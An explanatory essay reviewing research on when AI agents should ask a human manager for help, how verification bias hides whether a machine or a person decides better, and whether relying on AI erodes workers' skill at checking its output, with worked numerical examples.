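*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) adds a queue to the problem. A firm has to learn how often its chatbot succeeds on each type of task, while every failure adds to the work waiting for its staff.

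An agent can also ask for help when it needs it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle one purchase and lack one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't need it, and it can also ask the manager. She is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

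Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point it is better to ask someone. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the fact is in the records, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 21 per cent after one failure, 14 after two and 8 after three.

An agent's uncertainty alone doesn't determine when it should ask its manager a question. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the fact first. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule can always pick the right question for the manager to answer first if it scores each agent separately, since each question delays the others. Their policy instead estimates how much the tasks in each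 pair interfere with each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 0.07 per cent more than the best possible policy on average, and 18 to 31 per cent less than three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks.

The model assumes that the firm knows how likely a search is to succeed and that the manager's answers are always correct. A firm could estimate the likelihood of success from its agents' records. It should be more careful about assuming that the manager is always correct, because a manager who answers dozens of agents may start to give quick answers.

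### When nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out

All these calculations depend on the AI's error rate, and for some decisions a firm never learns it. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show in *Is Your Machine Better than You? You May Never Know* that a person supervising a machine may never find out which of them is better. She learns whether a decision was right only if it leads to an action that reveals the result. A doctor who orders a biopsy, for example, finds out whether a suspected tumour was real, but one who sends the patient home may not. This verification bias can lead people to adopt a worse machine, reject a better one, or remain undecided indefinitely.

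Choosing which products to stock has the same problem. Suppose a merchant and a tool disagree about 100 car parts, and the merchant gets her way every time. She keeps 50 that the tool would drop, and 30 of them sell well. She drops 50 that the tool would keep, and nobody sees that 40 of those would have sold well. Her visible record is 30 right out of 50, which seems to justify overruling the tool. Over all 100 parts, she was right 40 times and the tool 60 times. More experience won't correct her impression, because she never sees how the parts she drops would have sold.

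A small experiment would show how well she chooses which parts to drop. If the firm randomly picks ten of the parts she wants to drop and keeps them in a few stores, about eight will sell well. If she were as good at dropping parts as she seems to be at keeping them, only about four would, and eight or more would sell well by chance in about one of every 80 such tests. A firm could test its decisions to turn suppliers away in the same way, but ordinary orders rarely need such a test because sales usually show who was right.

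### Does reliance on AI wear away the skill to check it?

A planner who can no longer judge whether an order is sensible will miss bad ones however carefully she checks. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how much this ability matters. In its model, a worker can do a task herself or hand it to an AI and choose how hard to check the result. If she finds an error, she has to redo the task and may get it wrong too.

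In their main example, a worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65 per cent right. Two workers who are equally good at the task are each worth 6.75 per task to the firm when working by hand, so before the AI arrived the firm had no reason to notice any difference between them. But with full effort, one would catch 67 per cent of the AI's errors and the other 23 per cent. Both hand the task to the AI because it saves them time. The first finds checking worth the effort, so she is right 80 per cent of the time and is worth about 8.5 per task to the firm. The second does not, so she passes on the AI's answers, is right 65 per cent of the time and is worth 4.9.

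If years of relying on AI turned the first kind of worker into the second, the firm would lose almost half her value while she appeared to work faster. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. After the AI arrived, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 per cent before. The study compared two periods and wasn't an experiment, so other changes may explain the drop.

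In customer service, however, workers seem to have learned from an AI's suggestions. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied support workers who received AI-suggested replies. During outages, when the suggestions disappeared, the workers still handled chats faster than before they had the tool. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that without structured training such gains may end in dependency instead of deeper expertise. The support workers also read each suggestion and saw how the customer reacted, whereas a planner who approves an agent's finished orders gets much less practice at setting them.

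A firm can keep its planners in practice by having each of them set some orders without seeing the agent's figures. Twenty orders a week, at three minutes each, would take a planner an hour. The firm can also use these orders to keep comparing her performance with the agent's. If she no longer does better on any kind of order, the practice is worth paying for only so that she can take over if the agent breaks down.
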